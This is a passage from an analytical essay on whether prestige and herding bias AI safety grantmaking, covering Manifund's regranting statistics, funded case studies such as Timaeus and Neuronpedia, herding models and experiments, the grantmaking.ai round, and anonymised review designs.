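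Evaluators may have given returning projects more because they had learned which ones were good, or because those projects were older and had larger budgets. Bol and colleagues could separate the effect of winning from the quality of the winners because they knew who had narrowly lost. SFF's published lists contain only winners, so they don't allow the same comparison.

### Why a skewed list of winners does not prove bias

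The share of winners from leading universities depends on how many people from those universities applied and how often they succeeded. For Schmidt's programme, only the share of winners is public, and 18 of the 25 identified projects (72%) came from such universities. If those universities also sent 72% of the applications, their applicants were as successful as everyone else's. If they sent half, their applicants were about 2.6 times as likely to win, and if they sent 30%, 6 times as likely.

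Schmidt Sciences announced its awards, and SFF its 2025 round, without saying how many people had applied. The Alignment Project and grantmaking.ai have given figures, as has the smaller Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction by humans. In its first round, the fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. None of the three breaks its applicants down by institution.

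Even a large difference in success rates would not be enough to show bias. In the earlier example, applicants from the prestigious group had an average quality of 0.5 and the others had an average of 0. Suppose the two groups send equal numbers of applications and the funder, like the Alignment Project, can support only 7.5% of them. It would fund about 12% of the prestigious applicants and 3% of the others. Four out of five winners would come from the prestigious group, although the evaluator knew both averages and held everyone to the same standard.

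The example does not show that leading universities send better proposals, because an evaluator who only believed this could produce a similar list. A biased funder could also fund many outsiders if the outsiders who applied were exceptionally good.

Invited grants leave no record of rejections, so the relevant pool is everyone who could have done the work, and nobody has a list of those people.

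### The data that would settle it

Four kinds of record would be enough to answer most of the question for an open call, and each rules out an explanation that the others don't.

1. **Every application, by affiliation, country and career stage, with the stage it reached.** This would show whether a skew was already there among the applicants or appeared during selection. Grantmaking.ai has published the overall numbers: reviewers screened out 143 of the 581 applications and endorsed 91. Splitting each number by type of applicant would show where outsiders drop out.
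2. **Each evaluator's score before any discussion.** With these, a researcher could find the borderline applications and see whether those with equal scores had equal chances.
3. **Later results for the projects just above and just below the line.** People who don't know the applicants should judge these results, because citations and follow-on funding may themselves reward a famous name.
4. **A second set of scores for a sample of proposals with the names removed.** This is the only record on the list that would measure directly how much the names changed the scores.

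The AI Security Institute must already hold much of the first record, since it could count the institutions and countries that applications came from. It could publish a breakdown without naming anyone if it combined the smallest groups.

Collecting enough cases would be harder. If the Alignment Project's 60 grantees split evenly between leading universities and everyone else, a comparison of their results would reliably detect only a very large difference, of at least about 0.7 standard deviations. To detect a difference of 0.2, a researcher would need around 390 projects in each group, and an outcome test should use only borderline projects. UK AISI at first planned a second round for summer 2026 but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

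Funders would therefore have to pool their records, using the same categories and measures of success. BlueDot is the exception, because it has already made more than a thousand grants. But most of its grants are small, and bias in awards of a few thousand dollars might be quite different from bias in awards of a million.

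## What regranting changes

Most AI safety funders leave decisions to their own staff or to a panel, whereas each regrantor decides alone how to spend a donor's money. Supporters hope this helps lesser-known researchers, because a regrantor who has worked with someone doesn't need to rely on their university affiliation, but applicants may then need to know a regrantor to get funded.

The model comes from FTX's Future Fund. In February 2022 it invited 21 part-time grantmakers to spend budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars over about six months, according to *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*. The fund reasoned that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. After FTX collapsed, Manifund started a much smaller version in 2023 and has run it every year since.

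### How a regrant works

Manifund describes roughly the following process.

1. A donor gives money to Manifund, either for the whole programme or for particular regrantors.
2. A regrantor approaches someone, or picks from the proposals that anyone can post on the site.
3. The regrantor decides alone and writes an explanation. Manifund publishes it with the amount and the names of both parties.
4. Manifund checks that the grant is legal and fits its charitable mission.
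5. Manifund pays the recipient, sometimes less than a week after the regrantor's decision.

The regrantors in the first round were volunteers, and Manifund later said they should ideally spend at least five hours a month on the job.

Regrantors decide alone, which avoids the herding that a lead evaluator's score can cause and means that a project needs to convince only one of them. But nobody else can stop a regrantor who has misjudged a friend. One commenter on the 2023 launch, who had served on the Long-Term Future Fund, liked that fund's practice of averaging votes and thought their own grants were better when they worked on a team.

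The regrantor's personal contacts are central to the design. Manifund says good regrants are often "local", meaning they come from the regrantor's own network and larger funders don't know about them. It suggests asking friends and colleagues for leads. It would also rather see Evan Hubinger of Anthropic fund researchers he has mentored through the MATS programme than fund MATS itself. Many grant programmes would treat such relationships as a conflict of interest, but they are part of the reason Manifund gives Hubinger a budget.

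### Where the money has gone

In July 2026, Manifund's *Where regrantors give* listed 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million and spread over 201 projects. The 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, accounts for 146 of these grants, 88 projects and about $2.0 million. That is roughly 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026. Sorting the cycle's grants by size gives this distribution:

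| Size of grant | Number of grants | Total | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | 4 | $500,000 | 25% |
| $50,000 to $99,000 | 6 | $345,000 | 17% |
| $20,000 to $49,000 | 18 | $487,000 | 25% |
| $10,000 to $19,000 | 36 | $394,000 | 20% |
| $1,000 to $9,000 | 65 | $249,000 | 13% |
| Under $1,000 | 17 | $8,000 | under 1% |

The median grant was about $6,500, but two thirds of the money went to grants of $20,000 or more. The eight largest projects received about $1.11 million, or 56% of the total. Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. The next largest were Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney ($150,000); Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum ($135,000); and Apart Research, which helps newcomers publish safety research ($115,000). The other four were a feature film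 about humanity gradually losing control to AI, the explainer site AI Digest, research on "acausal" interactions between AI systems, and a blogging fellowship.

Judging by the project titles, about 64% of the money went to organisations and standing programmes, 18% to specific research projects, and 12% to media, advocacy and other work. Only about 6% paid for individuals' stipends, career changes and travel. This sorting is rough, and some research projects are probably the work of one independent person, so individuals may have received more than 6%.

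The smallest grants are the ones a large funder would be least likely to make. Six of them, worth about $5,500 in total, helped individuals travel to a conference or present a poster, including $900 for a student presenting interpretability work at NeurIPS. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, made all six. Together, Kidd and Austin Chen of Manifund made 54 of the 82 grants under $10,000. Both meet many newcomers through their jobs, so the programme's ability to reach unknown people may depend more on them than on its rules.

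Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave about $450,000 in 22 grants, and Joel Becker, then at METR, gave $351,000 in 11. Together they directed 40% of the money.

### Who gets a budget

In 2023, an anonymous donor provided $1.5 million and nominated the regrantors who received $400,000 each. Manifund's team chose the regrantors who received $50,000 each. A regrantor the donor nominated could therefore direct eight times as much money as one the team chose.

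Manifund also drew criticism for giving budgets of $50,000 each to two of its own staff, Chen and Rachel Weinberg, who was building the site and was married to him. A commenter asked whether Manifund was just choosing people it knew and liked. Weinberg agreed that nobody would have hired her as a grantmaker, but said that making grants herself had helped her fix problems with the site. Chen argued that critics should look at the grants she had made. One of her later grants went to Timaeus, which Manifund now considers its greatest success, though that does not show that the selection process was sound.

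Another commenter pointed out that the first group seemed to include nobody from Africa or Latin America, so its members would probably know the same people. A regrantor replied that they lived in Latin America and that this had "basically no effect" on what they funded. That doesn't really answer the objection, because someone can live in Latin America and still have mostly Californian contacts. Manifund acknowledged that the group was too concentrated in the United States, especially the San Francisco Bay Area.

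Manifund said it was choosing its 2025 regrantors for good taste in projects and people, enough time, coverage of different places and subjects, and a lack of other access to funding. The first ten it announced worked at organizations including DeepMind, Apollo Research, METR, Longview and the AI Futures Project. Several had received regrants themselves, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo. Gavin Leech had received $9,000 from Nanda and Kidd for a survey of AI safety research before becoming a regrantor.

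The announcement does not reliably show who gave out the money. It named Lisa Thiergart, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu, but the index shows no grants from them in the 2025 cycle. Kidd, Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Alexandra Bates were not named, and together gave about $425,000.

Manifund has also published a wish list of 34 regrantors for 2026, not all of whom have agreed. Fifteen have been Manifund regrantors before, and another four have received its grants. Six of the 34 work at Anthropic. One category is for people whose networks would bring in different fields, countries, organisations or age groups, and Manifund says its list "could use more of this". The only person in that category is a college student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety centre that has also employed two earlier regrantors.

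Inviting the same people back is reasonable if they have chosen well, and Manifund wants people who chose well to have more money to give. But the programme then keeps drawing on the same networks, and someone with equally good judgement who has never had a budget has no record to show.

Two other changes could narrow the range of regrantors. In 2025 Manifund mostly avoided professional grantmakers, but it now hopes to include some from Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic. They might fund projects too small or strange for their employers, but applicants already have to impress these same people elsewhere. Manifund also lets people with at least $50,000 to donate join as regrantors with their own money. These regrantors don't reduce anyone else's budget, and Manifund says it is especially interested in those whose networks other funders don't cover. But in AI safety, people with that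 much to give are often employees of the leading AI companies.

### From the applicant's reputation to the regrantor's

In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review of past grants for Manifund, Richardson explains why a donor might want a regrantor. Donors may know from public information that Hubinger is an expert who does good work, and by giving Hubinger a budget they can also benefit from what Hubinger privately knows about other people. So the donor still relies on a prestige signal, but it is about the regrantor rather than the applicant.

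Chen adds in the same review that famous regrantors make fundraising easier and the programme "seem more legit", though Manifund does not want to give this too much weight. A donor who chooses regrantors by fame could make the same mistake as the economics editors who gave extra weight to highly published referees.

Regranting can reduce the role of prestige among applicants the regrantor knows, because the regrantor can judge them more accurately. Applicants the regrantor doesn't know can still be at a serious disadvantage. In the earlier model of reputation, suppose two applicants both have a true quality of 1.0 and come from a group with an average of 0, and the bar for a grant is 0.6. Neither has a famous employer. The regrantor has worked with one of them, so the noise variance in judging that applicant is 0.25. The other is a stranger from an unfamiliar field, with a noise variance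 of 3. The acquaintance has a 69% chance of a grant, and the stranger has a 21% chance. This is not affiliation bias as defined earlier, because the regrantor is using information accurately.

A programme can make up for this by choosing regrantors with different contacts. Ten regrantors who each know 5% of the applicants will together know about 40% of them if their circles are unrelated, but only 5% if they all know the same people.

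The published reasons show how much these networks matter. In Manifund's index, Nanda says he asked Forethought to apply. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project asked several trusted people about the acausal research team before giving it $40,000. Becker's view of Lyptus was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". These may all have been good ways to learn about a project, but a stranger could not easily have benefited from them.

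Publishing the reasons for a grant does let outsiders see some of the relationships involved. Larsen included a conflict-of-interest note when funding Lightcone, and Lauren Mangla mentioned working for an organisation that had new projects with Lightcone. Many other funders' records would not show such ties.

### Insider knowledge and favouritism

Regranting is based on the claim that people close to a project judge it better than outsiders do. Researchers have tested similar claims at NIH and at economics journals, but not in AI safety.

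The NIH evidence comes from Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). The 2013 working paper version describes the method in more detail and covers almost 100,000 applications. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Good researchers get more citations, so comparing applicants whom reviewers have cited with those they haven't would confuse relationships with quality. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who have similar scientific credentials but less influence. Li therefore compared applicants reviewed at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent ones.

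Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. To see whether this was favouritism, Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. NIH applicants often propose research that is nearly finished, so Li could match the titles of both funded and rejected applications to papers the applicants published soon afterwards.

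The related reviewers favoured work like their own, but they were also better at recognising which of it was good. Scores matched later results over 50% more closely when at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area. Treating related applicants like everyone else would have reduced the quality of the funded research, measured by publications and citations, by 2% to 3%.

This modestly supports regranting. Citing someone's work is a much weaker connection than mentoring them or being their friend. An NIH reviewer is also one of dozens of people who vote on an application, so colleagues can outvote a reviewer who shows too much favouritism. In Li's theoretical model, a committee ignores a reviewer whose favouritism passes a certain level. A regrantor has no committee, and the main correction is that donors or Manifund can decline to renew the budget.

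The average gain also leaves out a cost to outsiders. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li worries that students at rural institutions or from minorities may decide not to enter a field that resembles an "old boys club". Comparing applications could not detect that loss, because those students never apply.

*Networks and productivity* (Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons, 2014), a study of more than 50,000 articles in 30 economics and finance journals, looks more encouraging at first. Universities published about twice as much in a journal when one of their professors was its editor as when none was. Articles by the editor's colleagues also received more citations than others, by roughly 10% to 20% in the 2012 version of the study. Brogaard and colleagues concluded that editors were using what they knew to find better papers,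 not doing favours.

Ductor and Visser (2022), in *Network Effects or Rent Extraction?*, checked who had written the extra articles, using data on the editorial boards of 106 economics journals from 1990 to 2011. The data included less senior board members as well as editors. Board members had written or co-written 73% of the extra articles, and essentially all of them in a set of 28 journals nearly identical to the earlier one. Articles that a board member wrote alone received about 23% fewer citations than the same people's articles in years when they were not on the board. The number of articles by colleagues without a board member as co-author rose by about 11%, and citations to those articles did not change significantly.

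Ductor and Visser found no sign that board members discovered neglected work by their colleagues or lowered the standard for it. The clearest warning for regranting is about people who fund their own work. In an earlier round, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, used $250,000 of a Manifund budget for the centre's new platform for writing about AI. Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of the platform, now called AI Frontiers.

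Richardson thought this was a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting, because a donor who wanted to support the centre could have given to it directly. Hendrycks disputed the choice of example and said that his regrant to WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge in AI models, would be a fairer one because it had had more time to prove itself. This is only one grant, and all of this was public. But insider knowledge adds least in cases like this, because donors already know that directors believe in their own projects.

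### Testing the success stories

To raise money for 2026, Manifund described six early successes: Timaeus, the research that led to Eleos AI, Neuronpedia together with Joseph Bloom's work, the WMDP benchmark, the newsletter ChinaTalk, and Apollo Research. The regrants behind them totaled about $740,000, a quarter of what regrantors gave before the 2025 cycle. Manifund chose these six from more than 100 projects after seeing how they turned out. It reasonably says that a few great successes can justify many failures, but almost any funder that made that many early bets in a fast-growing field would have some successes. The cases are therefore more useful for seeing what the regrantors contributed than for measuring how well they choose.

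Timaeus began as a six-month project on how structure develops inside neural networks during training, which its founders hoped to use for alignment research. Its first $143,000 came from Hubinger, Kidd, Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. SFF added $455,000 a few months later, and Coefficient Giving granted it $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025, the year before it merged into Resolution.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats these grants like investments in a start-up. Timaeus raised about $600,000 in 2023. If it deserves 20% of the credit for Resolution's $160 million grant, its share is $32 million, or 53 times what it raised in 2023. The $143,000 would then be "worth" $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total. Manifund calls 20% conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but its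 claim to have repaid the whole programme fails if Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit.

Even if the 20% is right, the calculation doesn't show that regranting led to better choices than other methods. It gives SFF's donations that year the same 53-fold return, because it treats all donations made in one year alike. SFF chose Timaeus through its application process only a few months after the regrantors did. Richardson thinks that Timaeus would probably have found other money, and that the regrantors' contribution was to let it start months earlier.

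The return also measures how much money other funders gave, not how much safer AI became. Jesse Hoogland, the founder of Timaeus, is "pretty sure" that the early public support played a significant role in getting money from SFF and others. If so, the regrant partly caused the success that Manifund uses to judge it. The same may have happened with the early winners in the Dutch grant study.

Other evidence also favours Timaeus, including its published papers, and Richardson tentatively thinks they have confirmed the main idea. The grant is also a good example of what an insider can know. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland through MATS before funding him, so he had seen him work when other funders had less to go on. But Hubinger did not find him by looking outside the usual circles.

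In October 2023, Becker gave the philosopher Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Becker's reasons for the grant relied heavily on prestige signals. He called Long "one of the world's top experts on AI consciousness" and mentioned strong professional links at leading AI laboratories. Doubt about whether to ask for support, rather than a lack of reputation, seems to have held Long back. A regrantor could settle that doubt quickly, while a fund that waits for applications might never have heard from him.

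Neuronpedia is the best evidence that regranting can help people who lack connections. It began as a $2,500 proposal for a game on Manifund's open platform and, according to Manifund, then caught the regrantors' attention. The project had not been funded before. DeepMind and Anthropic now both use it to study the inside of AI models. That is better evidence of success than follow-on funding, because researchers who use a tool every day find out whether it works. Bloom had been working independently for six months when he received $25,000, and his software is now widely used in the same field. In Neuronpedia's case, though, the open platform deserves some of the credit, because its creator did not have to know a regrantor to be noticed.

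Apollo is a weaker example, as Manifund admits, because Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and SFF had given it $2 million before three regrantors added $335,000. Richardson's review of earlier years found more grants like this. Regrants to Richardson's three favourites, Timaeus, ChinaTalk and Leech's survey, totalled about $189,000. The three Richardson thought less suitable for regranting, Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and the French policy group SaferAI, received $550,000. Chen noticed that these tended to be large grants from one very busy regrantor to organisations that already had plenty of money.

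## Do public comments and visible donations amplify prestige?

Researchers who know no regrantors can still post a proposal on a public platform, which should help unknown applicants. Public comments also give evaluators information that the proposal leaves out, such as a former colleague's view of the applicant, but whether this helps unknown applicants depends on who gets the comments. Visible comments and donations can also encourage herding, because everyone sees what earlier commenters and donors decided, and this may hurt unknown applicants.

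### How a small advantage grows in public

In the earlier model of reputation, two proposals had the same reading of 1.0, but the prestigious applicant's estimate of 0.75 was above the funding bar of 0.6 and the other's estimate of 0.5 was below it. Suppose each applicant also receives a public comment from someone who read the proposal independently, with the same amount of noise, and also rated it 1.0. The evaluator should now put two thirds of the weight on the readings instead of half, which raises the estimates to 0.83 and 0.67, so both applicants get funded. If only the prestigious applicant gets a comment, because more people know that applicant, the estimates are 0.83 and 0.5 and the gap widens. If the commenter only repeated someone else's opinion, the comment should not change either estimate.

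Economists model herding with donors who decide one after another. Suppose each donor privately judges whether a project is good or bad, and is right two thirds of the time. Before judging a project, donors think it has a 55% chance of being good if the applicant is well known, and 45% if not. Each donor can see what earlier donors decided, but not why, and gives if the project seems more likely to be good than bad.

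When donors can't see one another's decisions, the 10-point difference is too small to change what any of them does. Each donor gives only if they like the project, whoever the applicant is. When donations are public, the difference matters a great deal. If the first donor gives to a well-known applicant, every later donor will give too, even after privately judging the project to be bad, because the first gift and the applicant's name together outweigh that judgement. One gift is not enough for an unknown applicant, because a second donor who dislikes the project will still refuse. But if the first donor refuses an unknown applicant, all later donors will refuse too.

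| | Well-known applicant | Unknown applicant |
|---|---|---|
| **Donors can't see one another** | | |
| Chance that a given donor funds a good project | 67% | 67% |
| Chance that a given donor funds a bad project | 33% | 33% |
| **Donors see earlier decisions** | | |
| Chance that all later donors end up funding a good project | 86% | 57% |
| Chance that all later donors end up funding a bad project | 43% | 14% |

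The donors in this example are acting rationally, and the 55% and 45% could be accurate. Real donors are less mechanical, and many write down their reasons. Written reasons can stop the copying because they give later donors something to check, which a bare donation doesn't.

### Songs, seed money and other people's scores

The best-known experiment on visible popularity is by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006). According to *Of Songs and Men*, which fits a model of herding to the results, 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, visited a website offering 48 songs by essentially unknown bands. Some chose songs without knowing what others had downloaded. Others saw the download counts, either alone or, in the condition with the strongest influence, with the songs also ranked by downloads. The experimenters divided the participants in each of these two conditions among eight "worlds", which all started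 with no downloads and developed separately. If quality alone decided success, the same songs should have been the most popular in every world.

*Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009), a later analysis, reports that a song's success was only weakly related to its quality, that people tended to follow one another's choices, and that stronger social influence made outcomes more unequal and less predictable. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere. *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009) describes one world in which participants made 834 downloads, an average of about 17 per song. The top song had 81 and one song had none. Some inequality would have arisen even without social influence, because some songs were better.

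Nobody had heard of the bands, so the experiment shows the effect of herding without prestige. If funders behave similarly, early luck could decide which of several decent projects gets the most funding, and an applicant whose name attracts the first donors would have an early lead more often.

*Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews several of the many variations researchers have since run. Salganik and Watts gave songs false starting popularity, which weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success and reduced total downloads. Hogg and Lerman found that an item's position on the page mattered twice as much as social influence. A platform that sorts projects by money raised might therefore cause more herding than one that shows the same totals in random order. One laboratory version found no effect of social influence, but an experimenter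 directly supervised the participants. People who visit a funding site out of interest are probably more like the original web users than like these supervised participants.

*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015), a mathematical study of the same kind of market, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It shows that if the site lists songs by quality instead of popularity, social influence always makes the market more efficient and the best songs become hits. So visible popularity isn't harmful in itself, but the site has to know which songs are good, and funders of AI safety research have no such measure of quality when they make a grant.

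Van de Rijt and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of visible support by giving early donations to randomly chosen new projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, and nothing to a comparison group. Of the projects that received a donation, 70% went on to attract other donors, compared with 39% of the rest. Because the choice was random, the first gift did not depend on a project's quality. Early success also led to more success in similar experiments with endorsements of product reviews, awards for Wikipedia editors and signatures on petitions.

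However, larger early gifts in van de Rijt's experiments added little beyond what a small one did. This suggests that herding on a funding platform has limits and an unknown applicant could gain a lot from one modest donation. But the first gift in those experiments was random, while on a platform for AI safety it often comes from someone who already knows the applicant.

Donors on Kickstarter are mostly amateurs, and experts might be harder to sway. Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) asked 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools to score 47 early-stage research proposals. After scoring a proposal alone, each reviewer saw made-up scores attributed to other, anonymous reviewers and could then change their own. Reviewers did change their scores, women 13% more often than men, and the most highly cited reviewers 24% less often than everyone else. Reviewers who had given a very low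 score seldom raised it.

In a group that works this way, the final scores will move towards the opinions of its most eminent members, even if nobody knows who they are. That would make prestige matter more among evaluators, which is a problem if eminent reviewers judge no better than others, as Card and DellaVigna found at economics journals. If low scores are also hard to shift, showing reviewers one another's scores may do little to help an application that one of them scored too low. Teplitskiy and colleagues did not vary who wrote the proposals, so they did not test whether visible scores make reviewers favour famous applicants.

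### Who succeeds when anyone can give

Herding does not always favour the well known. Sauermann, Franzoni and Shafi (2019) studied more than 700 campaigns on Experiment.com, the largest crowdfunding site for research, and found that students and junior researchers were more likely to reach their targets than senior scientists. Women were more likely to succeed than men, and an applicant's earlier publications had little relationship with success.

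Ordinary grants tend to go to people with the kind of record that these donors ignored, and many large programmes do not let students lead projects. The crowdfunding study is therefore some of the best evidence that funding from the public can reach people without credentials.

The study is weaker evidence about who would do well on an AI safety platform. The campaigns were mostly for small sums, and a student's donors may include relatives and friends, who would give because of a personal connection, regardless of publications. The study also covers only people who chose to crowdfund. A senior scientist who does so may have a project that ordinary funders rejected, whereas a student may have had no other source of funding. And on Manifund, much of the money comes from regrantors and larger funds, who look at an applicant's record.

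### The grantmaking.ai round

The clearest attempt to open up AI safety grantmaking was grantmaking.ai's funding round in the summer of 2026. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a post published before the round, argued that insider networks hide most funding opportunities and that new donors never see what experienced grantmakers think. The organisers planned a public database with a "signal layer" of endorsements, comments and reviewers' top picks. They wanted a new donor with $500,000 to be able to quickly find 15 projects that several people the donor trusts consider excellent.

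This makes following others part of the purpose. That is often sensible for a new donor who can't judge research, if the people they follow reached their opinions separately. If one respected person endorsed a project and four others took that person's word for it, the five endorsements the donor sees would reflect only one person's judgment of the project.

*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced the round on 29 June. Anton Makiievskyi, a donor, funded it, and it offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project. Individuals could apply without a legal entity. Most of each application would be public, though applicants could keep sensitive details private. The organisers reserved $100,000 of the $1 million as grantmaking budgets for the best commenters.

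Manifund reports the following results:

| Outcome | Applications | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 581 | 100% |
| Screened out | 143 | 25% |
| Endorsed by reviewers | 91 | 16% |
| Funded | 33 | 5.7% |

The 581 applications in about a month suggest that the round made it easy to apply, though we can't tell from the count how many applicants came from outside the field. The funded projects received an average of $30,303, and at least 58 of the 91 endorsed projects got nothing. The reviewers could have given all 91 about $11,000 each, which was within the advertised range, but they made fewer and larger grants. A week before the priority deadline, Mckiev, who was answering applicants' questions with Brooks, thought there was plenty of money but too few great applicants. By the end, someone had to choose among projects that reviewers already liked, and a familiar name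 or an encouraging comment can tip such a close decision.

All three reviewers, Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, had made grants as Manifund regrantors in the previous year, and Kidd and Abramovitch had backed four of the same projects. Applicants to the round no longer needed to know a regrantor beforehand, but the reviewers still came from the same circle. A conventional record may have mattered less to Leech, though, since he told applicants that he wanted "weird maybe-cool ideas".

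On 20 July, with about a week left for decisions, commenter Ethan Cole warned that reviewers might anchor on the first few comments or on "recognizable names". He suggested collecting people's initial views privately, then checking how they changed after people read the discussion. This would have been similar to the experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues, but with real opinions instead of invented ones. Brooks agreed with the concern. The team had considered hiding reviewers' private reviews and scores from one another but had decided against it for this round.

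The reviewers could therefore see one another's opinions while they were still deciding, and the organisers were making decisions on a rolling basis. With so many applications, reading a colleague's score first would have been a tempting way to save time. It may also have been useful, since Kidd probably knew things about some applicants through MATS that Abramovitch, a professional trader, did not. Nobody has published evidence on whether the reviewers copied one another.

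The organisers also asked applicants to update their pages if they received money from elsewhere during the round. Evaluators need this information to avoid funding work that has already been paid for, but they can't use it without also seeing that another funder has endorsed the project.

The prize for commenters could help outsiders become evaluators. Before the round, the organisers had described the platform as a place where people could build a public record of good reviews and perhaps earn a budget. The prize's effect on herding depends on what counts as a good comment. If the organisers reward comments that match the reviewers' final choices, commenters have a reason to predict what the reviewers will like, much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculators do. Rewarding people for pointing out something that others missed would instead encourage independent judgement. Brooks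 invited comments that would help to "pick out awesome projects" but gave no criteria.

The organisers had listed "popularity contests" among the risks in advance, along with low-quality reviews and harm to people criticised in public, and thought all of them manageable. They had not decided how to handle negative comments, and considered showing them only to verified funders. This choice matters for unknown applicants. If people hesitate to criticise a project publicly, most visible comments will be friendly, and the number of comments will partly measure how many people know the applicant. A project with no comments may then look bad only because few people know the applicant.

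The plan had been to give out about $1 million a month if the first round went well. The organisers wrote in a 14 August retrospective that they had "many ideas for the future" but needed time to settle their plans, according to Manifund, and by 1 November they had not announced a second round. Rejected applicants got another chance because Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai. Lightcone Commons advertises that funders can easily "defer to grant evaluators" and split a project's cost with one another, so it too encourages donors to act on other people's judgements.

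### When several regrantors fund the same project

Manifund publishes each regrantor's grants, so it should be a good place to look for herding. In March 2026, Ethan Perez, Neel Nanda, Lauren Mangla and Ryan Kidd each gave $10,000 to Transluce for a project on democratic oversight of AI. Similar clusters appear throughout Manifund's index:

| Project | Month | Regrantors | Amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
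| AI forecasting by the AI 2027 team | May 2025 | 3 | $5,000 each |
| Apart Research | June 2025 | 4 | $50 to $100,000 |
| Inspect Evals | October 2025 | 3 | $10,000 to $20,000 |
| Forethought | February 2026 | 5 | $5,000 to $200,000 |
| Transluce | March 2026 | 4 | $10,000 each |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | June 2026 | 3 | $8,000 to $10,000 |

Of the 88 projects in the 2025 cycle, 25 received money from more than one regrantor. These 25 received about $1.28 million, nearly two thirds of the total, and averaged about $51,000 each, compared with $11,000 for projects with a single regrantor. In 22 of the 25 cases, at least two regrantors gave in the same calendar month. If grants had been spread at random over the cycle's 15 months, any two grants to the same project would have fallen in the same month about 7% of the time.

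This clustering looks like herding. Once one regrantor gave publicly, others could see the gift and the reasons for it, and a grant from someone as prominent as Nanda or Perez might have been especially influential.

But regrantors who coordinate would produce the same pattern. Four people might agree to split a $40,000 request equally, which would explain the matching amounts for Transluce. (The match is less striking than it seems, since $10,000 was the most common grant size, at 28 of 146 grants.) Regrantors may also give after others because they are reasonably waiting until a project has enough money to go ahead. One person asked Brooks for pledges that would take effect only if enough other people pledged too, because a small grant alone would not let them quit their job.

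Regrantors who judged well and independently would also often fund the same projects at the same time, because they see the same proposals when those are first posted and applicants have deadlines. Apart Research wrote in the title of its appeal that its funding would end in June 2025, and all its regrants came that month. The 7% figure is too low as a baseline because most projects look for money during only a few months of the cycle.

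In some cases, the regrantors' explanations help show whether other people's grants influenced them. When Perez gave Forethought $100,000, he wrote that its work had been among the biggest influences on his own safety research. He could have thought so without seeing anyone else's grant. But Nanda had asked Forethought to apply, and Perez might not have considered a grant that month otherwise. Austin Chen made what he called "a small initial offer" of $3,000 for the feature film about losing control to AI, and Leech gave $97,000 in the same month. This resembles van de Rijt's experiment, in which a small early gift attracted more money. But Leech wrote that he could personally confirm the filmmakers' claim about their low costs, so he seems to have had information of his own.

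A later donor needs to know which explanation is right, because it affects how much evidence the grants provide. Suppose four regrantors back the same unknown applicant, and each gift reflects a reading of 1.0 in the earlier model. The public record would show the same four grants whether the regrantors judged independently or copied one another. If the four readings were independent, the best estimate of the applicant's quality is 0.8. If one regrantor read the proposal and the other three copied, the best estimate is 0.5, which is below the bar of 0.6.

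The index gives only the month of each grant. Exact dates would identify the regrantor who gave first, who can't have copied an earlier donation on the site, but they would not reveal private conversations or show whether the others copied earlier donors or simply agreed with them. Timing settles little in the case of AI Digest, for example. Three regrantors funded it in June 2025, and Joel Becker followed with four grants totaling $72,000 between July and December. Becker could see all the earlier gifts, but his stated reason came from his own work on evaluating AI systems.

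## Ways to reduce the effect, and what they cost

Funders can hide applicants' names, keep evaluators from copying one another, limit what evaluators may consider, set money aside for newcomers, or decide close cases by lottery. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from general science funding, and little of it measures prestige directly. All of them require a pool of applications, so none can be used for invited grants, which make up most AI safety funding.

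### An anonymous first stage, then a check of the person

In this design, reviewers rank proposals without names. The funder then reveals who applied and asks only whether they can do the work.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which runs Britain's research councils, tried anonymous ranking in New Horizons, a scheme for speculative ideas in science and engineering. In the first round, which had 1,203 applications and 133 awards, a panel ranked the proposals anonymously, then learned the names and judged each team's "ability to deliver". UKRI (2025) reports that this last step changed no rankings. Denmark's Villum Foundation had the same experience. Perhaps the anonymous reviewers had already marked down the unrealistic plans, or panels dislike reopening a finished ranking.

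Award gaps between groups tended to be smaller in New Horizons than in comparable schemes, but UKRI's *EPSRC 'New Horizons' funding opportunities* (2025) finds clear evidence of this only for ethnicity and does not cover institutions. The best evidence on prestige still comes from the Beckman Foundation, where the top institutions' share of awards fell sharply. The NIH redaction experiment by Nakamura and colleagues and the Hubble reform produced more modest changes in racial and gender gaps.

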